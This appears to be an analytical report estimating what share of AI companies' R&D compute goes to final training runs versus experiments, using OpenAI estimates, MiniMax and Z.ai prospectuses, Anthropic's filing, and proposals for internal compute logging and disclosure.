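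The objection is correct, but it applies more to the title than to the estimate. Denain and Wu describe the remainder as scaling experiments, synthetic data generation, basic research and other R&D workloads, and they don't divide it further. Their estimate supports the claim that most of the R&D money did not go to the final runs of released models, but it doesn't establish how much went to tests or how much of the testing was fundamental research.

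For the title to be true on a strict reading, experiments must account for more than half of the $6.8 billion total, or over $3.4 billion. That is just over three quarters of the R&D compute spending that remains after subtracting final training runs. If OpenAI spent $3.77 billion serving customers on top of $5 billion for R&D, even the whole remainder would be only 51% of total compute spending.

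### OpenAI's spending since 2024

In September 2025, Epoch AI used projections reported by The Information to estimate that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute that year. The audited accounts that Zitron published in 2026 show $19.18 billion in R&D expenses for 2025, out of $34 billion in total costs. People familiar with the figures confirmed them to the Financial Times (*OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*).

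The $19.18 billion covers staff as well as chips, so it isn't a compute figure. The accounts show that $10.59 billion of it went to Microsoft, which Zitron thinks was most likely the cost of training models. If nearly all of the Microsoft payment was for compute, OpenAI spent more than the projected $9 billion, and roughly twice as much as in 2024. The total could be higher, because OpenAI also rents from other cloud companies.

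OpenAI didn't pay for all of this in cash. The Financial Times lists computing credits from Microsoft among the company's non-cash expenses, and The Decoder cites a TechCrunch report that these credits cover much of OpenAI's training costs, while the company pays for inference mostly in cash. An estimate based on cash spending would therefore understate R&D compute in particular.

The split between research and inference is less certain. R&D made up 62% of OpenAI's $17.2 billion in expenses to Microsoft in 2025. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes that year's compute as split roughly evenly between R&D and inference, with a higher share for R&D in 2024.

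Research inference may account for the difference. Zitron's Azure documents show $8.67 billion of inference in the first nine months of 2025, but OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft outside R&D were only $6.6 billion for the whole year. If both sets of documents are right and use the same prices for compute, at least $2.1 billion of inference must have been included in R&D. The definitions used here count that money as R&D, which keeps R&D's share near 62%. Counting it as inference instead would leave at most $8.5 billion for R&D, close to an even split between the two.

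OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). Epoch AI calls that roughly triple the 2025 budget, which is consistent with the $17.2 billion in expenses to Microsoft. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that forecasts The Information obtained earlier in the year include $32 billion for training models in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. If "training" means all R&D compute, R&D would take 64% of the $50 billion. But the $32 billion and $50 billion figures come from different occasions and may not use the same definitions.

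OpenAI's forecasts have also changed a lot. In the 2024 investor documents, OpenAI projected spending $10 billion on training and $5 billion on research in 2026, together less than half of the $32 billion it forecast later.

In September 2026, Epoch AI was still citing its 2024 estimate for the split between experiments and final runs. The final-run share probably fell in 2025, since R&D compute roughly doubled and GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Using half of the 2025 R&D budget would have taken more than ten runs at GPT-4.5's price. However, a reinforcement-learning run can cost a lot per operation, so GPT-5's final run may not have been cheaper in proportion to its lower compute.

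The remainder is also becoming a worse measure of experiments. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October 2026 finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Subtracting final runs from the R&D bill leaves the inference for those agents in the remainder, along with the experiments they help run.

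## What companies disclosed when they sold shares to the public

A company has to publish detailed accounts before it sells shares to the public. Anyone who estimates spending on experiments by subtracting the cost of final training runs from the R&D bill can use these accounts to replace a leaked figure for that bill with the company's official one. The accounts help less with the cost of the final training runs, which outsiders still have to estimate from what they know about the models.

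MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, suit the method well because they also publish most of their models. Anthropic, which filed to list in New York in October 2026, has a far larger compute bill but says much less about how it trained each model.

### Two Hong Kong listings

Denain and Wu took R&D compute spending from the two prospectuses. It was $141 million for MiniMax between October 2024 and September 2025, and $216 million for Z.ai between July 2024 and June 2025. They allowed for a lag between paying for a model and releasing it, as Epoch AI had for OpenAI. They set the lag at one quarter, so they counted the models that MiniMax released in 2025 and those that Z.ai released between October 2024 and September 2025.

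Denain and Wu priced the final runs with the usual formula and ran a simulation to estimate the uncertainty. In each of 50,000 draws, the simulation samples a utilisation, a price per GPU-hour and, for models whose developers disclosed too little, a number of operations. Adding up the runs gives one possible total per draw, and the published estimates are medians. Every model in a draw gets the same price and utilisation, because they regard both as market conditions rather than features of a model. This widens the uncertainty, because errors in price or utilisation can't cancel out across models.

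The last two columns below follow from their figures.

| Company | R&D compute | Final-run share | Final runs | Other R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $3.40 |
| MiniMax without its Hailuo video models | $141 million | 12.2% | $17 million | $7.20 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $7.10 |
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $9.40 |

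Z.ai's final training runs would have had to cost four times the estimate to make up half of its R&D compute, and MiniMax's would have had to cost 2.2 times the estimate.

Most of the uncertainty comes from converting operations to dollars. With the ranges that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, uncertainty about price and utilisation alone gives a 90% interval from about half to about twice the median. Their published interval for MiniMax without Hailuo is almost exactly as wide (6.4% to 23.5%, with a central estimate of 12.2%). Better counts of operations would therefore hardly narrow it, but a single disclosed chip-hours figure would narrow it a lot.

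The article gives two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, one in the main text and one in the appendix, and the choice between them also affects the result. Their midpoints are 10% and about 3%, so a reinforcement-learning run costs roughly three times as much under the second. Both passages describe the same simulation, and only its code could show which range it used. If reinforcement learning made up a tenth of MiniMax's final-run cost under the higher range, switching to the lower one would raise MiniMax's share from 22.6% to about 27%.

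### Problems with the bill

The R&D totals come from company accounts, but Z.ai's is incomplete. It covers the fees Z.ai paid to outside compute providers but leaves out the servers it owns or leases, because its prospectus doesn't separate out spending on the ones used for research. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of every final run, on any hardware, from the number of computing operations it took, so including those servers would raise the R&D total but not the cost of the final runs. If the missing spending equaled 20% of the fees, the final-run share would fall from 12.3% to about 10%. MiniMax rents all its R&D compute, so its total doesn't have this gap.

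The periods are harder to reconcile. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending, which cites pages in the same two prospectuses, puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. That should not exceed the $141 million given for those nine months plus the quarter before, so either the two figures use different definitions or one has the wrong dates.

If the $141 million covers nine months, Denain and Wu compared a full year of releases with three quarters of spending. Adding a fourth quarter at the average rate would raise the spending to $188 million and lower the final-run share to 17%. MiniMax was probably spending less in late 2024 than in 2025, so the correction would be smaller than this.

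Z.ai's numbers are odd. The same breakdown puts its R&D compute spending at $183 million in the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million of the $216 million for the second half of 2024. Spending would have had to grow more than fivefold from one half-year to the next. That is possible, but a mismatch in definitions seems at least as likely.

None of this changes the finding that final runs were a minority, because including Z.ai's own hardware or a missing quarter for MiniMax would lower final runs' shares. But a gap of ten percentage points between two companies may come from the accounting rather than from how they do research.

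### One video model

Much of MiniMax's higher share comes from one product, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax disclosed too little to estimate the model's training compute directly, so Denain and Wu used a median of $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They think this is reasonable because the Hailuo models brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter most to their business. Revenue share is a sensible guide to the order of magnitude, but it can't do much to narrow a tenfold range.

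The range matters because MiniMax's other final runs cost only about $17 million in total. The final-run share would be about 16% if Hailuo 02 cost $5 million and about 48% if it cost $51 million. At 48%, MiniMax would hardly count as an example of final runs taking a minority share.

The published figures for Hailuo are also not quite consistent. A share of 22.6% implies that final runs cost $31.9 million. Denain and Wu attribute about 40% of that to Hailuo 02, which would be $12.8 million, but their median estimate for the model is $18 million, or 56%. Removing the whole Hailuo family lowers the share to 12.2%, which implies that the family cost $14.7 million, less than the median estimate for Hailuo 02 alone.

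When costs have a long upper tail, as these do, the median of the total tends to be higher than the sum of the medians, but here it is lower. Adding $18 million to the $17 million for everything else gives a share of 25%, and taking $18 million to be 40% of the total gives 32%. Finding out which published number is off would require rerunning the simulation. MiniMax's central estimate is therefore between 23% and 32%, before any correction for the missing quarter.

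Leaving Hailuo out altogether understates the share, because it removes Hailuo's final run from the numerator but keeps all the experiments behind it in the denominator. As Denain and Wu point out, 12.2% is therefore a lower bound for MiniMax's other models. If Hailuo's share of R&D compute matched its 32.7% share of revenue, the remaining bill would be $95 million and final runs would account for 18% of it.

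### Do followers need fewer experiments?

A company at the frontier has to find out for itself which of many plausible ideas work. A company some way behind can learn from the leaders' publications or train on their models' output, and even just knowing that something is possible helps it choose which ideas to try. If this saves it a lot of experiments, final runs should take a larger share of its R&D compute than at a frontier company.

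MiniMax seems to fit the idea that companies learning from a leader spend relatively less on experiments. It spent $3.40 on other R&D compute for every dollar of final training, against OpenAI's $9.40. There is also independent evidence that it learned from a leader. Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on, more than it accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek or Moonshot of collecting. Z.ai fits poorly because its share of R&D compute spent outside final training was close to OpenAI's. Its model GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which could be a sign of copying, but models can also learn to do this from AI-written text on the web. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

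Three companies would be too small a sample even with perfect data, and these data are far from perfect. If the Hailuo video models are excluded, MiniMax spent $7.20 on other R&D compute per dollar of final training, practically the same as Z.ai. Uncertainty about a single video model can therefore explain the whole gap between the two companies. An error in the assumed market price can't, because it would move both companies' shares of compute spending in the same direction.

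Growth could also explain a low final-run share. Experiments for a model come before its final run, so spending in any period mixes the final run of one model with experiments for the next. Suppose each model's experiments cost three times as much as its final run, making the final run 25% of its development cost, and each half-year's model costs twice as much as the last. In the half-year when the company spends 1 unit on a final run, it also spends 6 on experiments for the next model, so the final run is one seventh, or 14%, of that period's spending. A company that grew as fast as Z.ai appears to have could therefore copy a great deal and still show a low share.

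The final-run share of compute may also be the wrong measure. Suppose a leader uses 90 units of compute on experiments and 10 on final runs, and a follower gets the same result with 9 and 1 because copying reduced the compute needed for both. The follower has used 90% less compute, yet its final-run share is still 10%. Training on a leader's output could well have this effect, since it can reduce both the number of experiments and the compute the final run needs. It also shifts some of the computing to the leader. Claude's responses to MiniMax were generated on chips that Anthropic was paying for, so that computing doesn't appear in MiniMax's R&D compute.

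Epoch AI argues against a strong version of the hypothesis. It points out that followers still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, and that copying takes time. Even a company that understood a rival's new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for its own training run. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when followers publish their models.

According to the article, training on a leader's output seems to help followers more. It notes that developers can transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion from Claude. It roughly estimates that this makes a follower's compute several times more effective, but less than tenfold. A follower would probably still have to do its own reinforcement learning, which it would need to set up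 and debug like any other research.

This is good evidence against the claim that followers can skip the experiments, but weaker evidence against the claim that they need far fewer. MiniMax spent about $109 million on non-final R&D compute, around a fortieth of what OpenAI spent in 2024. The accounts can't show how much of that difference is due to copying and how much to MiniMax attempting less. A better test would compare the total R&D compute that different companies used to reach the same level of capability.

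### Anthropic's compute bill

On October 26, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it offers shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the filing lists $8.945 billion in "compute and infrastructure" expenses for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025.

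Most of the $8.945 billion went to R&D, and less than a third went to serving customers, so at least $5.96 billion went to something else. Some of that may not have been R&D compute in the sense used here. "Infrastructure" could cover storage, networking and ordinary servers, and when staff use the company's own model, some of that inference neither serves customers nor develops models. The customer portion is also an estimate, according to Downing. "Most" only means more than half, so R&D may have taken as little as about $4.5 billion. A reasonable working figure is $6.0 billion, though it could be somewhat too high.

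Reports about the filing allow a rough reconstruction of compute costs by quarter. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives revenue of $376 million and compute costs of $2.51 per dollar of revenue for the first quarter of 2025. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts compute costs at $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Sacra, a research firm, puts them at $9.863 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Most of the remaining quarterly costs can be calculated from these figures by multiplication and subtraction.

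| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure |
|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.9 billion |
| April to June 2025 | $1.4 billion |
| July to September 2025 | $2.0 billion |
| October to December 2025 | $2.4 billion, if the leaked total for 2025 is right |
| January to March 2026 | $3.3 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $5.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $9.9 billion |

The leaked total is older than the filing. In December 2025, The Information reported Anthropic's own projections for that year. Epoch AI used them to estimate that Anthropic would spend $4.1 billion on training models, which it treated as R&D compute, and $2.7 billion on inference. Anthropic expected a 40% gross margin on revenue of $4.5 billion, and Epoch AI assumed that the other 60%, the cost of delivering its products, was all inference. Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative".

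The $6.8 billion total has held up well. Subtracting the filing's figure for the first nine months leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter, which is between the figures for the quarters on either side. If spending had grown at a steady rate from the third quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, the last quarter would have come to $2.6 billion and the year to $7.0 billion. The revenue figure was also close to the $4.6 billion that Parekh reports for 2025. This gives some reason to trust leaked totals in general, though this projection was made in December, when little of the year was left to predict.

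The filing gives less support to the split between R&D and inference. R&D's share of compute appears to have risen modestly, from 60% in the leaked figures to about two thirds or more in the first half of 2026. But the same numbers imply that the cost of serving customers fell from 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 to less than 19 cents in the first half of 2026. A large fall is plausible because Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its compute bill, but one this large and fast could also mean that the two sources define that cost differently. For example, the leaked margin could include payments unrelated to chips, in which case inference cost less than $2.7 billion in 2025.

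If R&D means roughly the same thing in both sources, Anthropic's R&D compute spending rose from $4.1 billion in all of 2025 to about $6.0 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly three times the yearly rate. Its compute bill rose another 76% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the number of chip-hours must have grown by less. About half of the third-quarter bill was $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, which Anthropic mainly blamed for its lower margin that quarter.

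### How large could Anthropic's final runs be?

Published accounts of the filing don't give a separate figure for final training runs, and Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so the method that worked for MiniMax can't be used here. A more recent disclosure makes a rough bound possible.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published the company's pretraining results on December 4, 2026. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. His co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point that day and added that some models were well below that level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In a social media exchange cited in *backslashN's Shortform*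 (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish clarified that the 10^26 figure covers reinforcement learning and other post-training as well as pretraining.

The following bound is this report's own calculation from these disclosures. The run of 10^26 operations priced earlier, at about $225 million on H100s, would have taken 3.8% of Anthropic's $6.0 billion R&D compute budget for those six months. The table repeats the calculation with less favorable assumptions.

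| Assumptions | Cost of 10^26 operations | Share of $6.0 billion | Operations that would use up half of the $6.0 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% utilisation, $2 per GPU-hour | $225 million | 3.8% | 13 × 10^26 |
| 25% utilisation, $2.35 per GPU-hour (the one-year contract price in March 2026) | $264 million | 4.4% | 11 × 10^26 |
| 15% utilisation, $3 per GPU-hour | $562 million | 9.4% | 5.3 × 10^26 |
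| Half of the operations at 25% utilisation and half at 5%, $2 per GPU-hour | $674 million | 11.3% | 4.4 × 10^26 |

The last row represents a model with a lot of reinforcement learning. Kaplan's limit covers that training, but it applies to the number of operations, not the cost. If R&D compute cost only $4.5 billion, all the shares in the third column would rise by about a third, and the largest would reach 15%.

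So one ordinary Claude model probably took less than a tenth of Anthropic's R&D compute for half a year. This is weaker evidence about the final-run share than it seems, because Anthropic released several models in 2026 and the word "most" in the statement allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting the statement. His working guess for the first version of Fable is 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

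Suppose the final runs Anthropic paid for in those six months were one run of that size and five at the 10^26 limit, for a total of 8 × 10^26 operations. They would have cost 30% of the $6.0 billion under the first row's assumptions, 75% under the third row's and 90% under the fourth's. The bound holds easily for a single model, but it can fail for a whole year's models under pessimistic assumptions.

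That scenario is probably too pessimistic. It assumes five models were right at the limit, when many were considerably below it. It also assumes every release was trained from scratch, but companies often build several releases on one base model, whose compute should be counted only once. Nesov suspects that Anthropic does this, continuing to pretrain an existing model instead of starting again. How much this matters depends on whether Anthropic counts the base model's compute as part of a later version's total.

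The choice of chip adds an error that could go in either direction. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and Forlini describes software that assigns work to chips to keep costs down. Anthropic therefore probably pays no more per operation than someone who rents H100s at the market rate. But final runs need very large numbers of connected chips at once, and the cheapest chips in the fleet may not be available in that form.

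On balance it seems likely that final runs took a minority of Anthropic's R&D compute in the first half of 2026, perhaps somewhere between 5% and 35%. The evidence is weaker than for OpenAI in 2024, where outsiders had a fairly good idea of which run was the expensive one. (Anthropic has also published a breakdown from its own records, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which is a different kind of evidence.)

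The spending left over after the final runs didn't all go to experiments, either. Kaplan's charts include three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic hadn't released by early December, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Any spending on these models counts as non-final R&D compute until Anthropic releases them, and Kaplan's statement about the 10^26 limit doesn't apply to them. If the August model was already in training before the end of June, some of the $6.0 billion went to training it.

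Kaplan's figure also matters for regulation, because some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations. IT之家 reports that Anthropic once called 10^26 operations a starting point for such rules and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish argues that rules should also account for what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, not only the size of one training run. The arithmetic above gives a further reason to doubt that a single run is a good measure of a developer, since a company could stay under 10^26 operations on every model it released and still spend $6 billion on R&D compute in six months.

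### SpaceX's prospectus

Denain and Wu hoped that share sales by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would let them repeat their analysis for larger companies. OpenAI hasn't listed yet. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. In the passage on compute that Willison (2026) quotes from its prospectus, SpaceX describes using its data centers for its own AI, including training Grok 5 at the Colossus II site, and renting capacity to other companies. The passage doesn't give an amount for xAI's R&D compute or divide the work into final runs and experiments, so it can't substitute for the Hong Kong accounts.

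The passage does show why estimating xAI's research from the size of its data centers can be misleading. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II. SpaceX owns those chips, but Anthropic uses them for its own work, so the rent counts as part of Anthropic's compute spending.

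## Records of chip use kept inside companies

A company can measure its own R&D compute directly. Its systems already assign jobs to chips, so it can record each job and its purpose, then add up the chip-hours in each category. The company doesn't have to assume a price per GPU-hour or a utilisation figure, the two assumptions behind most of the uncertainty in the MiniMax estimate. However, someone has to decide what each job was for, which takes most of the effort.

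### What the log contains

Dean and Larsen give the most detailed public description of an internal log of chip use, in their proposal to limit the compute used to make AI more capable. Each company would keep one database covering all the compute it uses. Each entry would list the job's GPU-hours, chip type and time window, plus details that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Further details in the log |
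|---|---|
| R&D | The job's owner, its code and datasets, the agent that started it (if any), and any jobs or agents it started |
| Serving customers | The customer's account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the text feeds into training |
| Internal inference | The internal account, the model, the number of tokens, whether the text feeds into training, and any R&D jobs launched |
| Monitoring | The owner, the model, the number of tokens, and the jobs being monitored |

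For the last three kinds, the company also keeps the transcript, unless it has promised a customer not to store the data.

One R&D entry in the paper's illustration is a job that took 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. The entry links to a training script and a dataset but doesn't show whether the job trained a model for release or tested an idea. R&D entries are the only ones without a field for the model. That is fine for the paper's purpose, but this field would most help someone separate experiments from final runs.

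Next the company sorts the jobs, using a mixture of AI and human judgment. The volume is probably manageable. Anthropic has already done a similar exercise with tasks instead of chip-hours, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a tree of 542 nodes. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated how automated it was. (This is where the figure of 26% of R&D work led by Claude comes from, so it isn't a share of compute.)

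Dean and Larsen classify a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on AI capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The category includes experiments, training, data generation and filtering, and any internal inference that supports capabilities work. They admit that the category is hard to define precisely, but think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute it has labeled as something else.

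A company with several kinds of chips can't simply add up their hours, so the proposal converts them all to one unit, such as an hour on an H100. The conversion ratio can change the shares that go to experiments and final runs, as well as the total. Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100-hours for experiments and 50,000 GB200-hours for a final run. The final run takes a third of the raw chip-hours, but 53% of the converted total if a GB200-hour counts as 2.3 H100-hours. That is about the ratio of peak speeds between Reflection AI's chips and an H100.

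No single ratio suits every job, because pretraining depends mostly on calculation speed and text generation mostly on memory speed. If a chip is much better at one than the other, a single ratio will overvalue it in some categories and undervalue it in others.

### What the company would publish

The log would stay private. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the share of compute in each category, its method, its conversion ratios, and an estimate of its error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. An outside auditor would check all this. Dean and Larsen suggest reporting the figures first in the safety framework that large developers publish under SB 53, a California law, and later in financial disclosures or under a dedicated regulation.

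If a tenth of the compute in that category belonged under capabilities, a random sample of 30 projects would miss all of it only about 4% of the time, assuming readers could recognize a misplaced project from its description.

The proposal comes with an invented example of a disclosure. The right-hand column below translates its categories into the terms used here.

| Category | Share of all compute | Where it belongs here |
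|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | R&D compute |
| R&D that doesn't add to capabilities | 4% | R&D compute |
| Serving customers, with the text later used in training | 2% | Serving customers |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | Serving customers |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | Serving customers |
| Idle chips | 7% | Whichever activity reserved them |

The paper summarizes this example as 66% of compute going to capabilities R&D, evidently by adding the 2% of customer inference that feeds into training to the 64%. Its second example, of a company that has slowed down, likewise assigns 20% to capabilities but only 19% to capabilities R&D itself. In the terms used here, R&D takes between 68% and 75% of the first company's compute, depending on who reserved the idle chips.

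The 66% is an illustration, not an estimate of what AI companies do. Dean and Larsen write that they published quickly and aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal.

Even a real disclosure in this format wouldn't reveal how much compute went to experiments, because experiments and final runs both fall under capabilities R&D. The proposal doesn't need to separate them, because a company could get below a cap by running fewer experiments or by training smaller models. The invented company from the start used 30 units for experiments and 8 for its final run, but its disclosure would show only the R&D total of 55 units, and a reader couldn't work out either number from that.

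On deliberate misreporting, the authors find basic logging insufficient and estimate that added auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

### Anthropic's figures for one week

Anthropic has published real figures of this kind, though far fewer. In September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI, the company proposed three measurements that would let the public follow AI development inside companies. One was how a company allocates its compute. Anthropic said it chose this measurement because compute is among the easiest inputs to AI research to verify (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

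The snapshot covers July 13 to 20, 2026. About 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D that week went to safety research. The company's R&D compute spending averaged roughly $230 million a week in the first half of the year. At that rate, the safety share would be about $14 million.

The 6% is a conservative figure. IT之家 reports that Anthropic didn't count work that improves both safety and capabilities as safety research, which matches where Dean and Larsen draw their line. The figure also leaves out the compute for the filters that check for misuse. That choice matters quite a lot. In the invented disclosure above, safety-type R&D is 4 of 68 units of R&D, or 6%, but adding the filters to both numbers would make it 8 of 72, or 11%. (The first of these percentages is the same as Anthropic's. The example appeared two months after Anthropic's figures and may be modeled on them, so the match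 isn't independent evidence.)

Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* says that AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute that week. IT之家 reports instead that safety work took 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research, which would be twice its share of Anthropic's R&D compute overall.

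These are very different claims. If EconoTimes is right, AI-driven research was still a fairly small user of chips in July. If IT之家 is right, the figures put only a loose limit on it. Safety work within AI-driven research can't exceed all safety work, so

12% × AI-driven share ≤ 6%

and AI-driven research took at most about half of R&D compute. IT之家's reading seems somewhat more likely, because its account came out within hours of the publication and describes the method in much more detail. On the other side, EconoTimes mentions that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and anyone who wanted to do that would need to measure the share first.

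A figure for "AI-driven" compute depends on whether it includes the training runs that agents start or only the agents' own inference. The inference might be tiny compared with the runs, so a figure that includes the runs could be many times higher. Only the inference might be counted as labor.

#### Final runs in the snapshot

Anthropic's percentages are shares of "AI R&D" compute, and neither account splits that compute between final training runs and experiments. There is one hint that the total includes large training runs. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute doesn't represent the overall effort behind it. That comparison makes most sense if the total includes frontier training.

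If so, the 6% depends on what else was running. If a large training run took 40% of R&D compute that week, safety research would have been 10% of everything else. Without the run, it would have been 6% of a total made up entirely of smaller work. We can infer almost nothing about experiment compute from the published 6%, except that final runs took at most 94% of R&D compute.

A single week's records would be a poor guide to the final-run share for the year, even with a full breakdown. Suppose a company uses 100 units of R&D compute every week, with 15% of the year's total going to two eight-week final runs. Those runs use 780 units over 16 weeks, or about 49 units a week. A one-week snapshot would put the final-run share at about 49% during a run and at zero otherwise, and would almost never show the annual share of 15%.

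Anthropic may well have been training the model it released in August in mid-July. A log compiled then could not have shown whether that was a final training run, because nobody knew yet whether the company would release the model.

The use of AI in research is also changing too fast for one week to represent a year. IT之家 reports that Claude led under 1% of R&D work in February and 26% six months later. Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes and says that comparisons between companies would need common methods and independent verification. It plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations access to its internal systems and data so they can monitor these measurements, among other things.

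### Meta's split in 2022

Large technology companies tracked how they divided their AI computing long before anyone proposed using this information to slow AI down. *Sustainable AI* (Wu et al., 2022), a paper from Meta, reported that about 10% of the company's AI infrastructure went to experimentation, 20% to training and 70% to inference. People sometimes cite this split as evidence that experiments take little compute.

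The three numbers are shares of power capacity, the electrical power set aside for each kind of work, not shares of energy used or operations performed. For one of the company's recommendation models, the same paper reports that about 31% of energy went to data handling, 29% to experimentation and training combined, and 40% to inference. Excluding data handling, experimentation and training used 42% of the energy (29 of 69), compared with 30% of power capacity company-wide. Part of that gap may come from comparing one model with the whole company.

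Without inference, the ratio of experimentation to training is 10:20, so training took two thirds of development. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs took about a tenth. But two thirds is probably too high for Meta's final-run share, because its training stage began once an idea looked promising and often included further tuning on production data, some of which would count as experiments here.

Most of the contrast comes from the kind of AI that Meta was running. Its biggest systems were recommenders, which choose the posts and ads each person sees. They make predictions whenever someone opens the app, and this inference adds up to a lot of computing across billions of users. Meta was not unusual in this. *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (2022) cites 2019 estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that inference accounted for 80% or more of demand for AI computing. Inference was about 26% of OpenAI's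 compute spending in 2024, according to the figures Epoch AI used.

A recommender also goes out of date quickly, because people's interests and the available posts keep changing, so Meta repeatedly retrained its models on new data. Wu and colleagues report, for example, that the company retrained search models every hour and translation models every week. Each retraining put a new version into service, so it counts as final training, but it mostly repeated a training recipe that the company already knew would work. A frontier lab does a few very large runs a year and changes the recipe nearly every time, so it has far more to test for each model it releases.

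Meta's split is therefore good evidence about a mature business built on recommender systems, but it isn't a reason to expect the same split at a frontier lab. It could become more relevant if language-model companies settle on a training recipe and spend most of their compute serving customers, though Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show no sign of that yet.

### Reading experiment compute from a disclosure

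A disclosure would need a few additions before anyone could read experiment compute from it without subtracting an estimate.

| What the company would publish | Why it is needed | What Dean and Larsen's proposal has |
|---|---|---|
| Total chip-hours, by chip type | Percentages can't show whether research compute is growing | Percentages and conversion ratios |
| Chip-hours for the final runs of released models, with each shared base model counted once | To separate final runs from the rest of R&D | Final runs included in capabilities R&D |
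| Separate figures for tests, synthetic data, unreleased models and research agents | To separate experiments from other non-final work | One combined figure, though the log's links to code and agents would help |
| Totals for a year or more, with later corrections | Large runs start and stop, and companies shelve models | Reports every two weeks, which readers could add up |

The simplest change would be to give every training job in the log a model identifier. When the company released a model, it could look up all the jobs that contributed to it, including those that generated text during reinforcement learning, and label them as final. All other jobs would stay non-final. The company would then have to revise its old reports, much as governments revise economic statistics.

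Purpose is harder to record, because one job can have several. A large run might test a new architecture and, if it goes well, also produce the model for next year's product. Asking researchers to state the purpose when they start a job would at least prevent the company from labeling every failed run an experiment afterwards.

If a company objects that publishing the size of each final run would help its competitors, it could publish one yearly total for all final runs. An auditor could also estimate the share of R&D compute that went to final runs from a random sample of the log, without the company publishing any individual run. If the true share were 15%, an estimate from 30 randomly sampled GPU-hours could easily be off by 13 percentage points, but one from 1,000 would usually be within about two. Many of the sampled hours would come from the same few large runs, so the auditor would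 have far fewer than 1,000 jobs to classify.

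## Research projects that publish their development compute

The bottom-up method is to list every run behind a model or a paper, estimate the operations, chip-hours or energy each one took, and add up the estimates. Company bills and internal logs instead give a total that someone has to divide up. The bottom-up method doesn't require a leaked budget, but it requires a complete list of runs, which usually only the people who did the work have.

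For a language model with N parameters and D training tokens, the usual rule of thumb gives the operations in one run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

One of Hugging Face's small ablations, which trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, therefore took about 2.7 × 10^20 operations. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. This omission matters little for short texts but a lot for very long ones.

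### Pricing one paper

Everett, Xiao and colleagues trained tens of thousands of models for *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), mostly to learn how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to a model's parameters) should change as models get wider. The project came largely from Google DeepMind. They tested combinations of three optimizers, four recipes for scaling a network with its width, several assumptions about how parameters line up with the data, more than a dozen learning rates, and fourteen model sizes up to 26.8 billion parameters.

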